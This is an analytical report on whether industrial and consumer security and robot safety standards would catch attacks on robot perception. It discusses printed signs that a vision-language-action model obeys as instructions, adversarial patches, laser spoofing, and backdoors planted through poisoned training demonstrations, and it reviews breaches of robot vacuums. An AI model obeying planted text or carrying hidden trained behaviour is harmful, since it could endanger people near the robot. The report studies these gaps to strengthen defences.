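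KUKA identified the certified controller as the KR C5 in its July announcement, but as the KR C5-2 in a later release for the American market, *KUKA Becomes First to Achieve Security Level 2 Certification for Robotics Industry* (2026). In the later release, the company describes Level 2 as protection against deliberate attacks by people with limited resources and technical expertise. Neither release includes the certification body's name or a certificate number.

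It also doesn't specify which configuration the evaluators examined. This matters because customers can have an NVIDIA board installed in the KR C5 to run AI, initially for KUKA's own vision applications, according to Fertigungstechnik's *KUKA presents the operating system iiQKA.OS2* (2025). If the evaluators examined a controller without the optional board, the certificate doesn't cover the vision hardware and software that come with it.

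Techman Robot's certificate, for its TM AI Cobot S Series of collaborative robot arms (arms designed to work near people), sounds broader. Automation World's *25kg Payload AI Cobot* (2023) lists a built-in vision system and AI among the series' features. SETN's *駭客入侵鋼鐵人？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, wrongly calls this the world's first Level 2 certificate under Part 4-2. KUKA had announced its own more than two months earlier, and UL Solutions had certified EtherCAT before that. SETN's narrower claim, that Techman is the first maker of collaborative robots with built-in visual AI to have this protection, may well be true.

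Techman Robot's *TMflow 2.26 Third-Party Vulnerability Risk Mitigation* (2026) cites IEC 62443 as a new benchmark. It describes a software release that mainly addresses known flaws in other suppliers' components, a more conventional security concern than visual AI.

A buyer would need the exact target of evaluation, the software version and the statement of applicability to find out whether the evaluation included the vision software. Even if the evaluators included every camera and model, they would have tested them against the component requirements (CRs) in Part 4-2, only a few of which relate to a robot's perception.

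### Pictures on their way to the model

CR 3.1 requires a component to protect the integrity of the information it transmits and, from Level 2, to verify that the information it receives is authentic. CENELEC gives the example of a sensor's measurements being changed on their way to a receiver. If an intruder on the robot's network substitutes a forged camera frame, a digital signature on each genuine frame would expose the forgery.

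A printed patch on a crate changes the scene before the camera captures it. The camera then takes an accurate picture of the patch, and its signature on the image is valid.

CENELEC's guidance on CR 3.1 also mentions vibration and electromagnetic interference, because they could corrupt information in the communication medium. It suggests shielded cables and connectors, but these would not stop the sound attack on a drone's gyroscope, because the rotation reading is already false when it enters the cable.

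In the draft, CR 3.1 applies only to a component's external interfaces, so certifying the whole robot can require checking less of the path between camera and model than certifying the controller alone. If the evaluation covers only the controller, the camera is an external device and the requirement applies to its connection. If the evaluation covers the whole robot, the same cable is internal and the requirement no longer applies. An evaluator might still check the cable, because CENELEC includes internal communication in its general description of system integrity.

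### The weights file

CR 3.4 requires integrity checks on software, configuration and other stored information, which can include the file that holds a model's weights. From Level 2 the component must also check where the information came from, and from Level 3 it must send an automatic alert if it discovers an attempted unauthorised change. The maker decides which files need these checks and must justify any exclusions. An evaluator would have good reason to object if the weights were excluded, since they determine how the robot moves. CR 3.10 also protects models that arrive as updates, by requiring the component to verify an update before installing it from Level 2 upwards.

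Like signed updates, these checks protect against someone replacing the model but not against hidden behaviour it learned in training. CENELEC explains that a component needs a trusted reference for its checks, such as cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of "known good" software. If the training data contained poisoned demonstrations, the maker would hash the poisoned weights as the trusted reference, and the robot would then protect them against any change.

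CR 3.2 requires protection against malicious code, but it is unlikely to help against a backdoor in an AI model. In the matching test, a laboratory runs a malware scanner, and the product passes if the scanner finds nothing. Malware scanners look for programs they can identify as harmful, but a backdoor is spread over the model's numbers, which look much like those in any other model.

The evaluator also examines the maker's inventory of components and the risks of those from outside suppliers. The inventory could reasonably include a VLA downloaded from an unknown source, but it can be complete without the recordings used to train the VLA, because they are not software components.

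### Is a camera an "external interface"?

CR 3.5, on input validation, is the requirement that most plausibly covers attacks on perception. In the draft, it requires a component to validate input data that arrives through an external interface and can affect the component's security. CENELEC defines an external interface as a physical or logical interface accessible from outside. Its examples are machine, network and user interfaces, and APIs (connections between programs).

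A lens arguably fits this definition, because it is physical, it faces outward, and what comes through it affects what the robot does. A microphone for spoken commands fits better, because it is a user interface in the ordinary sense.

Treating the lens as an external interface causes problems elsewhere in the draft. At Level 2, CR 3.1 requires the component to verify the authenticity of the information it receives on each external interface, so the robot would have to establish that the light from shelf 14 is authentic. One of the test modules calls for flooding each external interface with network traffic, which makes no sense for a lens. The draft does allow a maker that cannot reasonably meet CR 3.1 to rely on protection from the surroundings or explicitly accept the risk. The broad reading is therefore possible, but the definition was almost certainly written with sockets, wireless links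 and screens in mind.

The problem disappears if the evaluation covers only the controller, because the camera socket is then clearly an external interface and the pictures are input data. But the criterion for CR 3.5 is that the component withstands *invalid* input. CENELEC recommends checking syntax, length and semantics, and gives out-of-range values, invalid characters and incomplete data as examples of what to look for. A picture of an adversarial patch is not invalid in any way the draft describes, since it has the right number of pixels and every pixel has a permitted value.

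An ambitious evaluator could interpret only the word "semantics" broadly enough that it might include checking whether the picture makes sense. CENELEC gives no method for checking this in a photograph, and most of the problem is building software that can reliably tell a misleading picture from an unusual one.

The 2019 wording of CR 3.5, which current certificates are based on, supports the broad reading better in one respect than the draft amendment does. It covers input that a component uses to control an industrial process, as well as input through external interfaces that directly affects what the component does. A picture that guides a robot arm fits the first description whether or not a lens counts as an interface. Under the draft, the input must be able to affect the component's *security*, and a maker could argue that a patch only disrupts the robot's work. The amendment may therefore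 weaken the case for including cameras, probably unintentionally. In practice little may change, because the 2019 text requires checks of syntax, length and "content" but doesn't define what the content of a picture must satisfy to pass.

### Data taken as instructions

CENELEC's guidance on CR 3.5 says that validation should prevent a component from misinterpreting data, for example by "unintentionally interpreting data as instructions". That phrase closely describes prompt injection, such as when a VLA obeys the text on the sheet of paper on shelf 14.

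CENELEC's examples come from ordinary software, such as SQL injection, in which text that someone types into a form becomes a command to a database. Like the command injection behind UniPwn, this is much easier to prevent than prompt injection. But the guidance doesn't limit the warning to databases, so an evaluator who wanted to test for prompt injection could cite it, and a maker would struggle to explain why it doesn't apply.

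The weak point is again the pass criterion. The words on the sheet are valid English, so it isn't clear that resistance to "invalid input data" includes ignoring them. Even if an evaluator decided that it did, the draft doesn't specify a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate. CR 3.5 comes close to a yes on the first two of the four questions for judging a scheme, whether it names the attack and whether it requires a defence. It fails the third because it has no test with a pass mark.

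Another possible argument relies on the rules for mobile code, which CENELEC defines as code or script from an outside source that a component can execute without anyone explicitly installing it. A printed order has much the same effect on a VLA. However, the definition's examples are scripting languages such as JavaScript, and the remedy is to verify the code's origin before running it, while a robot has no comparable way to find out who wrote a sign.

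### Stopping when something is wrong

CR 3.6 looks more promising, because it concerns the effect of an attack, however the attacker got in. If an attack prevents a component from operating normally, the component must be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state. The requirement applies at every level to components that connect to an industrial process. The maker can choose to cut the power, hold the last good value or switch to a fixed value. For the example robot, cutting power to the wheels or setting their speed to zero would be sensible. Holding the last value may be fine for a valve, but it would keep the robot driving at its last commanded speed.

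The robot can only switch to this state if something detects that normal operation has ended. A crashed program or a failed network link is easy to detect. But a model that has mistaken a patch for a clear path keeps producing movement commands at the usual rate, and the controller executes them without registering a fault.

Some attacks can be detected. Nagata and colleagues, for example, caught most laser spoofing in simulation by comparing the laser-based position with data from the motion sensors. A maker could have an alarm like this trigger the predetermined state and would then have a good defence under CR 3.6. But the draft doesn't require the alarm. Its criterion is that each output behaves deterministically, and it recommends as evidence a description of what each output does when the component can't maintain normal operation. An attentive evaluator would ask how the robot detects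 that condition.

### The 22 tests

The draft sorts its test modules into three grades. Grade 1 has 11 modules, Grade 2 adds 6, and Grade 3 adds 4, plus one optional module. CENELEC labels the annex containing the modules "informative", which normally means it is not binding. However, the main text requires makers to apply the annex and pass all the modules that apply to their product.

Most of the 22 modules cover software or network connections. A laboratory scans for open ports and default passwords, checks the product's software against databases of known flaws, and confirms that the product recovers after a flood of traffic. These tests are valuable for a robot, and a thorough search for weaknesses in wireless interfaces might have caught a flaw like UniPwn before the robots went on sale. However, none of the modules includes showing a camera an altered scene or sending a false signal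 to a sensor.

Some of the modules use fuzzing, in which a tool sends invalid, unexpected or random data to an interface and monitors the reaction. CENELEC suggests at least eight hours for each interface and protocol. The basic module covers only digital communication protocols for which test suites exist, so it doesn't apply to the light that reaches a camera. A laboratory could show the robot thousands of random patterns, but the result would be misleading, because the simulated patch experiments showed that a robot can be robust against random patterns and still be vulnerable to a designed one. Testers also use fuzzing mainly to find crashes, restarts and lasting errors, and a robot that picks up the wrong object may show none of these.

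Grade 3 includes fuzzing that a tester tailors to the product and its threats. The tester can also fuzz files, which could in principle include images.

Manual penetration testing, also in Grade 3, allows a wider range of attacks. Experienced testers try whatever seems promising, and CENELEC expects them to cover all the security aspects that could be relevant. A tester could show the robot a printed sign to see whether it obeys. Whether anybody does so depends on the tester's background, and the framework that CENELEC suggests as a guide comes from OWASP, an organisation best known for web application security. If the robot obeyed the sign, the maker would have to correct the weakness or document why it isn't relevant. The remaining risk would also have to be acceptable in the surroundings for which the maker designed the robot.

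### Could the threat model bring cameras in?

A defender of IEC 62443 can reply that a standard doesn't have to list every attack. Part 4-1 requires the maker to write a threat model, which describes how somebody might attack the product. If a robot steers by camera and reads shelf numbers, a threat model that leaves out the cameras is incomplete. CENELEC's draft requires the evaluator to check whether the threat model is complete and consistent with the robot's intended use. The maker also has to rate each risk and decide how to treat it, and Part 4-1 includes tests of whether the treatment works.

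This is a good argument, and the definition of the security levels makes it stronger. Level 2 covers protection against attackers with simple means, generic skills and low motivation. Somebody who tapes a note to a shelf fits that description, and plain printed notes worked fairly often on two of the three models in the photograph-based tests. A maker seeking Level 2 could perhaps leave out adversarial patches by arguing that tuning one takes specialist skills, but would find it hard to justify leaving out the notes.

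A diligent maker could therefore use IEC 62443 as it stands to test a robot against deceptive scenes. The standard doesn't force makers to do so, because they also write the assumptions. The threat model has to match the "product security context", which is the protection the maker expects the robot's surroundings to provide. As under the Common Criteria, a maker could assume that only trusted people place objects near the robot. The maker could then leave notes and patches out of the threat model, and it would still match the security context. However, CENELEC asks the evaluator to check that such documents are reasonable as well as consistent. An evaluator of the example robot could point out that parcels arrive from outside every day.

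The draft gives little help to an evaluator who hasn't thought of attacks that deceive a sensor. One annex matches the requirements with a list of threats, which includes tampering with data in storage, in transit and during processing, but not deceiving a sensor. The traditional terms of threat modelling can cover cameras but don't draw attention to them. Alias Robotics analysed a commercial mobile robot under IEC 62443 by identifying its attack surfaces, trust boundaries and entry points. An analyst using this method would list a camera as an entry point only if they regarded light as something that can carry an attack.

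Even when a threat model includes such attacks, the maker chooses the test and decides what result counts as a pass, subject to the evaluator's agreement. Buyers rarely see the threat model or the test results. Two robots could carry the same Level 2 certificate even if one maker spent weeks testing its robot with misleading signs and the other assumed that nobody would put one up.

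## What do security standards for connected consumer devices check in a home robot?

Makers of home robots mostly follow ETSI EN 303 645 rather than IEC 62443. ETSI EN 303 645 is a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for consumer devices that connect to a network. Its examples include baby monitors, door locks and washing machines, and it clearly covers robot vacuum cleaners too. It does not cover the example robot, because it excludes devices meant mainly for industrial use.

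According to the standard's introduction, reproduced in iTeh's *CYBER*, the baseline is meant to stop "elementary attacks on fundamental design weaknesses", such as passwords that are easy to guess. It does not focus on prolonged or sophisticated attacks. In slides for ETSI, Pandza and Meister list TÜV Rheinland as offering certification to the standard, and TÜV Süd and VDE as offering tests against it.

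### Thirteen groups of provisions

The September 2024 edition has 13 groups of security provisions. Five concern ways into the device: default passwords, key storage, secure communication, exposed interfaces and software integrity. Three concern upkeep: handling vulnerability reports, supplying updates and checking usage data for signs of security problems. The other five cover protecting personal data, letting users delete it, coping with outages, easy installation and validating input. A separate chapter covers privacy.

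Some provisions are mandatory and others are recommendations. A maker can skip a recommendation but has to record the reason. ETSI (2024) publishes almost the same text as a technical specification, TS 103 645, with a table that marks each provision as mandatory or recommended.

ETSI's standard requires anyone changing security settings over a network to authenticate first, but it only recommends authentication for using the device's other functions over a network. According to ETSI's note on that recommendation, "functionality" can include access to actuators, the parts that make a machine move. In principle, a maker could let anyone on the home Wi-Fi drive the robot, write down a reason for not following the recommendation, and still conform.

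EN 303 645 also only recommends threat modelling, so a maker can skip it and record a reason. An assessor may therefore have no threat model to examine, whereas an evaluator working from IEC 62443 can object if the maker's threat model leaves out the cameras.

### A camera can be a user interface

EN 303 645 is clearer than the IEC 62443 drafts about whether a camera or microphone counts as an interface. It lists "audio/video recorder" as an example of a user interface, alongside buttons and screens, and its definition of a physical interface includes audio and optical interfaces.

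One mandatory provision requires the device to check data that arrives through user interfaces for "unexpected data input", to prevent manipulation and failures. Another requires the same for network interfaces. A spoken command to a home robot is clearly input through a user interface. A sign that somebody holds up to the camera arguably is too, but a sign that the robot drives past is a harder case, since nobody is using the camera to operate the robot.

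ETSI's examples suggest a narrower meaning. Two are SQL injection and a device that receives program code where it expected text. In the third, which comes closest to sensor spoofing, a temperature sensor receives a value outside the possible range, and the device discards the value and logs the event.

A range check of this kind would reject a room temperature of 900 degrees, but it would not detect somebody warming the sensor with a hand. The false walls in the laser spoofing experiments would also pass, because a wall three metres away is an ordinary scanner reading. The words on a printed sign would pass too, because they are in the expected format. ETSI covers attacks on AI models in a separate standard, EN 304 223.

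The provision fits conventional attacks much better. ETSI describes the kind of mistake behind UniPwn, and the remedy it gives is to "escape" the input so that the device treats it only as text.

### How a laboratory tests the device

ETSI's *CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2021), known as TS 103 701, sets out how to test a product against the 2020 edition of the standard. The maker first fills in two documents, one listing the provisions that the product meets and the other describing how it meets them. The laboratory then checks whether the described design would satisfy the provisions (a conceptual test) and whether the real device behaves as described (a functional test).

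The laboratory does not have to be independent. Makers can also use TS 103 701 to assess their own products, and its definition of a test laboratory includes a department of the maker.

**Sensors.** The standard requires the maker to document every external sensing capability in a way that users can understand. To check this, the laboratory

- finds the documentation where the maker says it is;
- judges whether a user with limited technical knowledge could follow it;
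- looks for obvious sensors that the maker has left out, if necessary by opening the casing.

ETSI wants to rule out hidden sensors because an attacker could use altered firmware to switch one on. The provision belongs to the group on personal data and addresses the risk that a camera could be used to spy on the household. It doesn't cover whether somebody could deceive the camera. As long as the manual mentions the camera, a robot would meet the provision even if it brakes for phantom obstacles or obeys a stranger's sign.

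The laboratory assesses whether the maker's input validation methods cover user interfaces, network connections and APIs. It then tries to get unexpected data past each method. TS 103 701 suggests tools that generate data with the wrong format, value, quantity or order, and web scanners that look for SQL injection. The product passes if the laboratory finds no indication that unexpected data gets through.

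An inventive tester could count a misleading sign as unexpected data, but testers aren't required to try one. The laboratory may also choose the source of input for each method, so it could test a method through the web interface without using the camera.

EN 303 645 doesn't name attacks that mislead a robot through what it sees around it. Its requirement to validate input calls for a defence against them only if read generously, and the test has a pass criterion for malformed data but none for deceptive pictures. An outside body checks the result only if the maker or a label scheme asks it to.

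TS 103 701 requires only "basic effort" in testing, but it describes a fairly capable attacker, who is proficient, has up to a month, works from public information and can buy specialised equipment at reasonable cost. Such an attacker could print a sign, and might manage to tune an adversarial patch on a freely available model.

The description fits attacks on perception poorly because the attacker's motive is different. TS 103 701 describes somebody collecting devices for a botnet, a network of hijacked machines used to attack third parties. This attacker doesn't care about any particular device and will generally move on from one that has no fundamental weakness. A person who puts a sign in front of a robot usually cares about that robot or the people near it.

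### The DJI Romo breach

In February 2026, news outlets reported that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, had tried to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. According to Lichtenberg (2026), he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that proved he owned the robot. The servers responded as if he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

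A man who found a flaw in DJI robot vacuums could see live camera pictures, listen through microphones and view floor plans of strangers' homes. According to TechRadar, he could also control the robots. He reported the flaw through The Verge instead of exploiting it, and DJI told Popular Science that the issue was "resolved" (*Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*).

The accounts differ on the cause. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the exposure to a vulnerability in authentication. DroneXL (2026) reports that the robots exchanged messages with DJI through a broker, a server that sorts messages into named topics and passes them to whoever has subscribed. The broker had no access controls for individual topics, so any logged-in customer could subscribe to everyone's.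 On this account, authentication worked, since Azdoufal was a DJI customer, but there was no check on what a customer could see after logging in.

That distinction determines whether EN 303 645 would have helped. The standard covers a device's interactions with "associated services", which include the maker's cloud. It requires good cryptography for sensitive personal data passing between the two, and gives a home security camera's video stream as an example. But encryption doesn't help when the server itself sends the video to the wrong customer.

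The tests have the same gap. TS 103 701 assumes that the laboratory does not control the cloud services, and for this provision it has the laboratory examine the encryption between the robot and the server. The fault was at the edge of the standard's scope and outside what this test examines, so a Romo could have passed with the fault in place.

A laboratory could run a better test at little cost by registering two robots to two accounts and trying to reach one robot with the other's token. It would need the maker's consent to do this on a live service, but the maker is normally the one paying for the assessment.

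### The Ecovacs breaches

Ecovacs, another maker of robot vacuums, had two separate security problems in 2024. In May, strangers took over Deebot X2 vacuums in several American cities and shouted abuse through the speakers. The company blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites. In August, researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke showed that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take control of several Ecovacs models and then reach their cameras and microphones over the internet.

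The Bluetooth weakness was in the robot itself, so it was well within the scope of EN 303 645. If a laboratory had missed it, the testing would have been at fault, or at least too shallow.

The stolen passwords are a less clear case. A mandatory provision requires the device to make password guessing over a network impracticable, and the accompanying text mentions credential stuffing. But owners of such vacuums log in to an account on the maker's server, so the server has to detect the attempts. In one of ETSI's examples, the client application locks the account after repeated failures. An assessor could accept that, even though an attacker can try passwords without the maker's app.

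In all of these breaches, the cameras recorded the room accurately and the wrong person received the video, but nobody deceived the robot's perception. The OECD monitor counts the Romo case as an AI incident because the vacuum navigates with AI, but the fault would have been just as serious in a stationary camera. The flaw in DJI's broker and a robot's obedience to a printed sign are separate problems, and fixing one would not fix the other.

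### EN 18031 and the Radio Equipment Directive

EN 303 645 is voluntary, but a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi must also comply with the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, whose three cybersecurity requirements have applied since August 2025. NIST's *NB Assessment Checklist* (2025), an American form for bodies that assess products under the directive, summarises them as protecting the network, protecting personal data and privacy, and protecting against fraud. According to the testing company BSI, the EN 18031 series has one part for each requirement. A vacuum with a camera falls under the first two, while the third concerns equipment that handles money.

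EN 18031 relies heavily on decision trees. The maker lists the robot's interfaces and the things that need protection, such as keys, settings and personal data. For each one, the assessor answers a series of yes-or-no questions that end in "pass", "fail" or "not applicable".

Data stored on the robot, such as a floor plan, is assessed roughly as follows. If the robot's intended surroundings already restrict access to authorised people, the requirement for secure storage may not apply. Otherwise, the robot passes if it stores the data with a suitable protective mechanism and a check confirms that the mechanism works as described.

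The first question in the decision tree for access control is whether the maker intends the public to have access. If not, the robot must control access itself, unless its surroundings or a legal obstacle exempt it. An assumption about the home can therefore remove a requirement from the assessment, as with the security context under IEC 62443. For network interfaces, the assessment covers which services the robot exposes in its factory settings and whether they are necessary.

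iTeh's *EN 18031-2:2024* (2024) describes the part on personal data, which includes input validation and the documentation of sensing capabilities, much like EN 303 645. The duty to validate input applies where the input could affect what the standard protects. A sign that made a robot send its video to a stranger would affect personal data, so an assessor could bring it under this duty. If the sign made the robot drive into a toddler, it would be harder to include, since the three requirements protect networks, data and money.

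The directive regulates the equipment but not the maker's servers, so applying the decision trees would probably not have revealed the fault in DJI's broker either.

A maker needs no outside test if it applies the harmonised standard in full and gets the presumption of conformity. The European Commission attached restrictions when it cited EN 18031 in January 2025. For instance, a product gets no presumption if users can choose not to set a password. Its maker then has to go to a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess such products.

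### What the labels add

Three government labelling schemes build on baselines like these, but the amount of outside testing varies a good deal.

| Label | Who checks the product | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Cyber Trust Mark | An accredited laboratory tests it, and a label administrator reviews the result | Voluntary; lead administrator withdrew in December 2025 |
| Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme | Levels 1 and 2 rest on the maker's declaration; Levels 3 and 4 need laboratory tests | Running since 2020; voluntary for most products |
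| Japan's JC-STAR | One and two stars rest on the maker's declaration; three and four need an outside evaluation | Opened in March 2025 with the one-star label |

The American mark has had the most trouble getting started. The Federal Communications Commission adopted its rules in March 2024 and chose UL Solutions to lead the programme, but the company withdrew before the mark appeared on products in shops.

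NIST IR 8425, the baseline behind the mark, has one advantage over EN 303 645 because it applies to the whole product, including the app and any cloud service the device needs for its main functions. It requires the product to restrict access to its interfaces to authorised people, services and components. On a plain reading, DJI's broker would have failed that requirement because it let any customer read every other customer's messages, though a laboratory would still have had to test for the flaw.

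Products labelled under the same scheme can have met very different requirements, and Singapore's scheme is the clearest example. Level 1 covers basics such as unique passwords and software updates, and Level 2 adds requirements for how the maker develops the product. At Level 3 a laboratory analyses the software for known weaknesses, and at Level 4 it carries out penetration tests.

A penetration tester could choose to hold a sign in front of the robot's camera, as under IEC 62443. But testers have limited time and work from a baseline that covers passwords, interfaces and data, so they have good reason to start with the Bluetooth connection.

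## Do robot safety standards protect against deliberate deception of sensors?

Robot safety standards mainly address accidents. They set requirements for brakes, emergency stops, contact forces and the sensors that detect people. Since 2025, the main standard for factory robots has also had a short clause on cybersecurity, but it covers networks and logins rather than misleading images. Still, safety standards require functions that can stop a deceived robot before it hits anyone. These functions arguably protect people from injury better than anything in IEC 62443 or the consumer standards.

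### What a safety assessment examines

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including its tools, fences and scanners. New editions of both parts came out in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the 2011 editions and finds that the design chapter of Part 1 has roughly tripled in length. It now includes overload tests, and it requires the arm to hold a safe position if the power fails. A mandatory annex covers how to measure the time and distance a robot needs to stop.

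Part 1 also sorts robots into two classes. A Class I robot's arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Every other robot is in Class II and needs more reliable safety functions. The example robot's arm would almost certainly be in Class II, because the Class I speed limit is very slow for warehouse work.

ISO 10218 covers only part of the example robot. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1 does not cover hazards from mobility when an arm is attached to a mobile platform, so it applies to the arm but not to the driving. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. According to BSI's *ISO/NP 26058-1 Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, ISO 26058-1 is for other industrial mobile robots. ISO lists it as a working draft.

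ISO 13482 covers service robots, such as household assistants and robots that carry trays in restaurants. The current edition dates from 2014. According to ISO, its replacement entered formal approval in July 2025, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that it was still at that stage in September 2026. The new edition bases its requirements on the conditions under which robots and people touch.

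### How often a safety function may fail

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from PL a to PL e, the most demanding. Each level corresponds to a range for the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, written PFH_d. A dangerous failure is one that would leave the robot unable to stop when it should. For PL d the range is

10⁻⁷ ≤ PFH_d < 10⁻⁶

which means between one failure in ten million hours and one in a million. ISO 10218 requires PL d for Class II robots and only PL b for Class I, as Hartmann and colleagues report. Makers can instead use the safety integrity levels (SIL) of another standard, IEC 62061, in which SIL 2 covers the same range as PL d.

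The 2011 edition also required redundancy, so that a single fault could not disable a safety function. Under the 2025 edition, a maker can omit redundancy if the failure rate is low enough. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, supplied by the chip maker Analog Devices and written by a member of the ISO committee, gives the threshold as 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that rate, a robot running continuously would have its first dangerous failure after nearly 260 years on average. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would have just under two dangerous failures a year.

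Engineers calculate these rates from how reliable the parts are and how well the system checks itself. For example, a design without redundancy could meet the threshold with a mean time to dangerous failure of 62 years and self-checks that catch 90 percent of dangerous faults. Both figures describe how equipment breaks down.

### Why the rate says nothing about an attacker

A dangerous failure only hurts someone if a person is in the way. If the robot's operator notices and repairs each fault quickly, the rate of dangerous encounters is roughly

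λ × p

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures and p is the share of the time that somebody is in the robot's path. With λ at the threshold above and p at an invented 2 percent, the result is about one encounter in 113 million hours.

An attacker can choose the moment, which makes p equal to 1. The failure rate λ no longer matters either, because the attacker doesn't wait for a part to break. The risk now depends on q, the chance that one attempt to deceive the sensor succeeds. If q is 30 percent, an attacker needs about 3.3 attempts on average, even if the sensor would have run for millions of hours without a fault. A scanner that resists every false pulse and one that resists none could both meet PL d.

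Redundancy and self-checks don't necessarily protect against sensor deception. Two independent circuits rarely break at once, but a false echo can mislead both if they process the same light. Self-checks test for faulty components, and during such an attack every component works as designed. Standards for road vehicles, such as ISO 21448 and UL 4600, already treat dangerous behaviour without any fault as a separate problem.

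### What the safety standards say about security

The new cybersecurity clause in Part 1 of ISO 10218 requires the maker to assess cyber threats and add protection against any that could create a safety risk. Hartmann and colleagues describe this protection as secured communication interfaces, user authentication and encryption. Part 2 has a matching clause for the installation, as the British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025), shows. The foreword to Part 1 limits the new requirements to cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety".

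The protective measures suggest that the committee had networks in mind, and encryption does not stop a printed sign from deceiving a sensor. A careful maker could still count such a sign, or a laser pulse, as a cyber threat. More detailed guidance may come from ISO 20218-3, which the same committee is writing, according to ELE Times.

ISO 10218 also covers misuse that a maker can reasonably foresee. The usual example in machine safety is a worker who bypasses a safety guard to get a job done faster. It would be a stretch to count hiding a message in a parcel as misuse, because the person who hides it isn't using the robot. A warehouse worker who holds up a sign to see what the robot does fits the category better.

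For security, ISO 10218 refers to IEC TS 63074, a technical specification on protecting the control systems that carry out safety functions. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) describes its focus as "intentional malicious actions", which sounds promising. But the specification applies the seven headings of IEC 62443, and the countermeasures it adds concern

- multi-factor authentication and network architecture;
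- portable devices, wireless links and remote access;
- attacks through a direct physical connection.

It also has a clause on protection against corruption, the subject of the European standard EN 50742.

IEC TS 63074 excludes deliberate tampering with hardware, such as rewiring or bypassing a sensor, and leaves the design of individual devices to other standards. A malicious laser pulse aimed at a safety scanner uses no network, changes no wiring, and exploits a weakness in the scanner's design, so the specification gives an assessor little reason to consider it. Willert (2026), in *Security for Safety*, a talk for the safety equipment maker Pilz, similarly describes the threat as an "unauthorised change" to a machine, but an attacker can deceive a sensor without changing the machine.

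The standards for the sensors themselves address tampering and accidental interference, but offer less protection against deliberately false signals. IEC 61496 covers protective equipment such as light curtains and safety laser scanners. IEC cites it as one of the standards that deal with foreseeable physical manipulation, such as a worker tampering with a sensor. The series also includes tests with interfering light, from ordinary lamps or from another device of the same design. These tests help against the accidental interference found in factories, but an attacker can time each pulse to imitate a real echo. IEC TS 62998 covers other safety-related sensors and combinations of sensors, and addresses how dependably they detect people in the conditions expected where they will work, such as dust, rain and sunlight. A maker could add hostile signals to those conditions, but would have to devise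 the tests.

### Can a simple stop make the model's mistakes harmless?

A safety engineer could reply that none of this matters much, because the example robot doesn't rely on its AI model to avoid people. An attacker can make the model mistake a person for a crate, or a sign for an order from the fleet server, but the scanner's separate circuit will still stop the robot because the scanner has no camera and doesn't interpret text.

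The best argument that existing safety certification already deals with much of the problem is that the safety circuit is separate from the AI model, so nobody has to prove anything about a model with billions of weights. There are good reasons not to rely on the model for safety. *ARC* cites ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind test of whether models keep to the physical limits of a particular robot. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all broke the limits at least 30 percent of the time. Those models are now out of date, but a safety circuit must fail less than once in a million hours, and designers cannot wait for a model to become that dependable.

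How far ahead the scanner must look is a matter of arithmetic. Part 2 of ISO 10218 has a mandatory annex on this distance for robots that slow down or stop as people approach. The calculation for a robot on wheels works in much the same way:

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + v_r² / 2a + M

The first term is the distance a person walks towards the robot before it stops. It depends on the walking speed v_h, the reaction time T_r of the scanner and brakes, and the braking time T_s. The second term is how far the robot travels at speed v_r before the brakes act, and the third is how far it travels while braking at deceleration a. M is a margin for measurement errors.

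Suppose the example robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, so that braking takes one second. Engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the scanner has to trigger the stop when a person is about 3.5 metres away:

S = 1.6 × 1.3 + 1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² / 3 + 0.2 = 3.48 metres

This calculation does not depend on how the VLA interprets the scene. If the numbers are right and the scanner detects the person, the robot will stop before the two come into contact.

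### What has to stay out of the model's control

The numbers are correct only if the model cannot change them. A deceived VLA might command a higher speed or pick up a crate heavy enough to make the brakes less effective. The table shows how this affects the required distance.

| Part of the distance, in metres | As planned | Heavy load, braking at 1.0 m/s² | Speed of 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 2.08 | 2.88 | 3.68 |
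| Robot before braking | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Robot while braking | 0.75 | 1.13 | 3.00 |
| Margin | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | **3.48** | **4.66** | **7.78** |

A protective zone of 3.5 metres would be far too short in both cases. The robot therefore needs a second safety function that limits its speed whatever the model commands, and ISO 10218 covers the monitoring of speed limits. It also needs either brakes that can stop it while it carries the heaviest crate the arm can lift or a separate check on the load.

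The packing table is harder because a robot that stops 3.5 metres from every person can never bring a crate to someone standing there. One solution is to slow the robot and shrink its protective zone near the table, and to limit how hard the arm can push. But if the VLA or the ordinary navigation software decides whether the robot is at the table, an attacker who deceives it can make the safety circuit apply the smaller zone in the middle of an aisle, even though the circuit itself is working correctly.

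An assessor who wants to rely on the separate stop should therefore trace every input to it, including speed, load, position and operating mode, and check that none comes from a learned model. A certificate for the scanner cannot establish this, because the scanner's maker doesn't know how the robot's maker will connect it.

### Deceiving the safety scanner

An attacker could also target the scanner itself. Adding a phantom obstacle to its readings would make the robot stop, which is inconvenient but normally safe. To cause an injury, the attacker has to prevent the scanner from detecting a real person or delay the detection.

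Even a short delay in detection can cause a collision. If the scanner in the example above first detected a walking person at 2 metres instead of 3.5, the robot and the person would collide about 0.7 seconds later, with the robot still moving at roughly 0.9 metres per second. The robot would not hit someone standing still, because it needs only 1.2 metres to stop.

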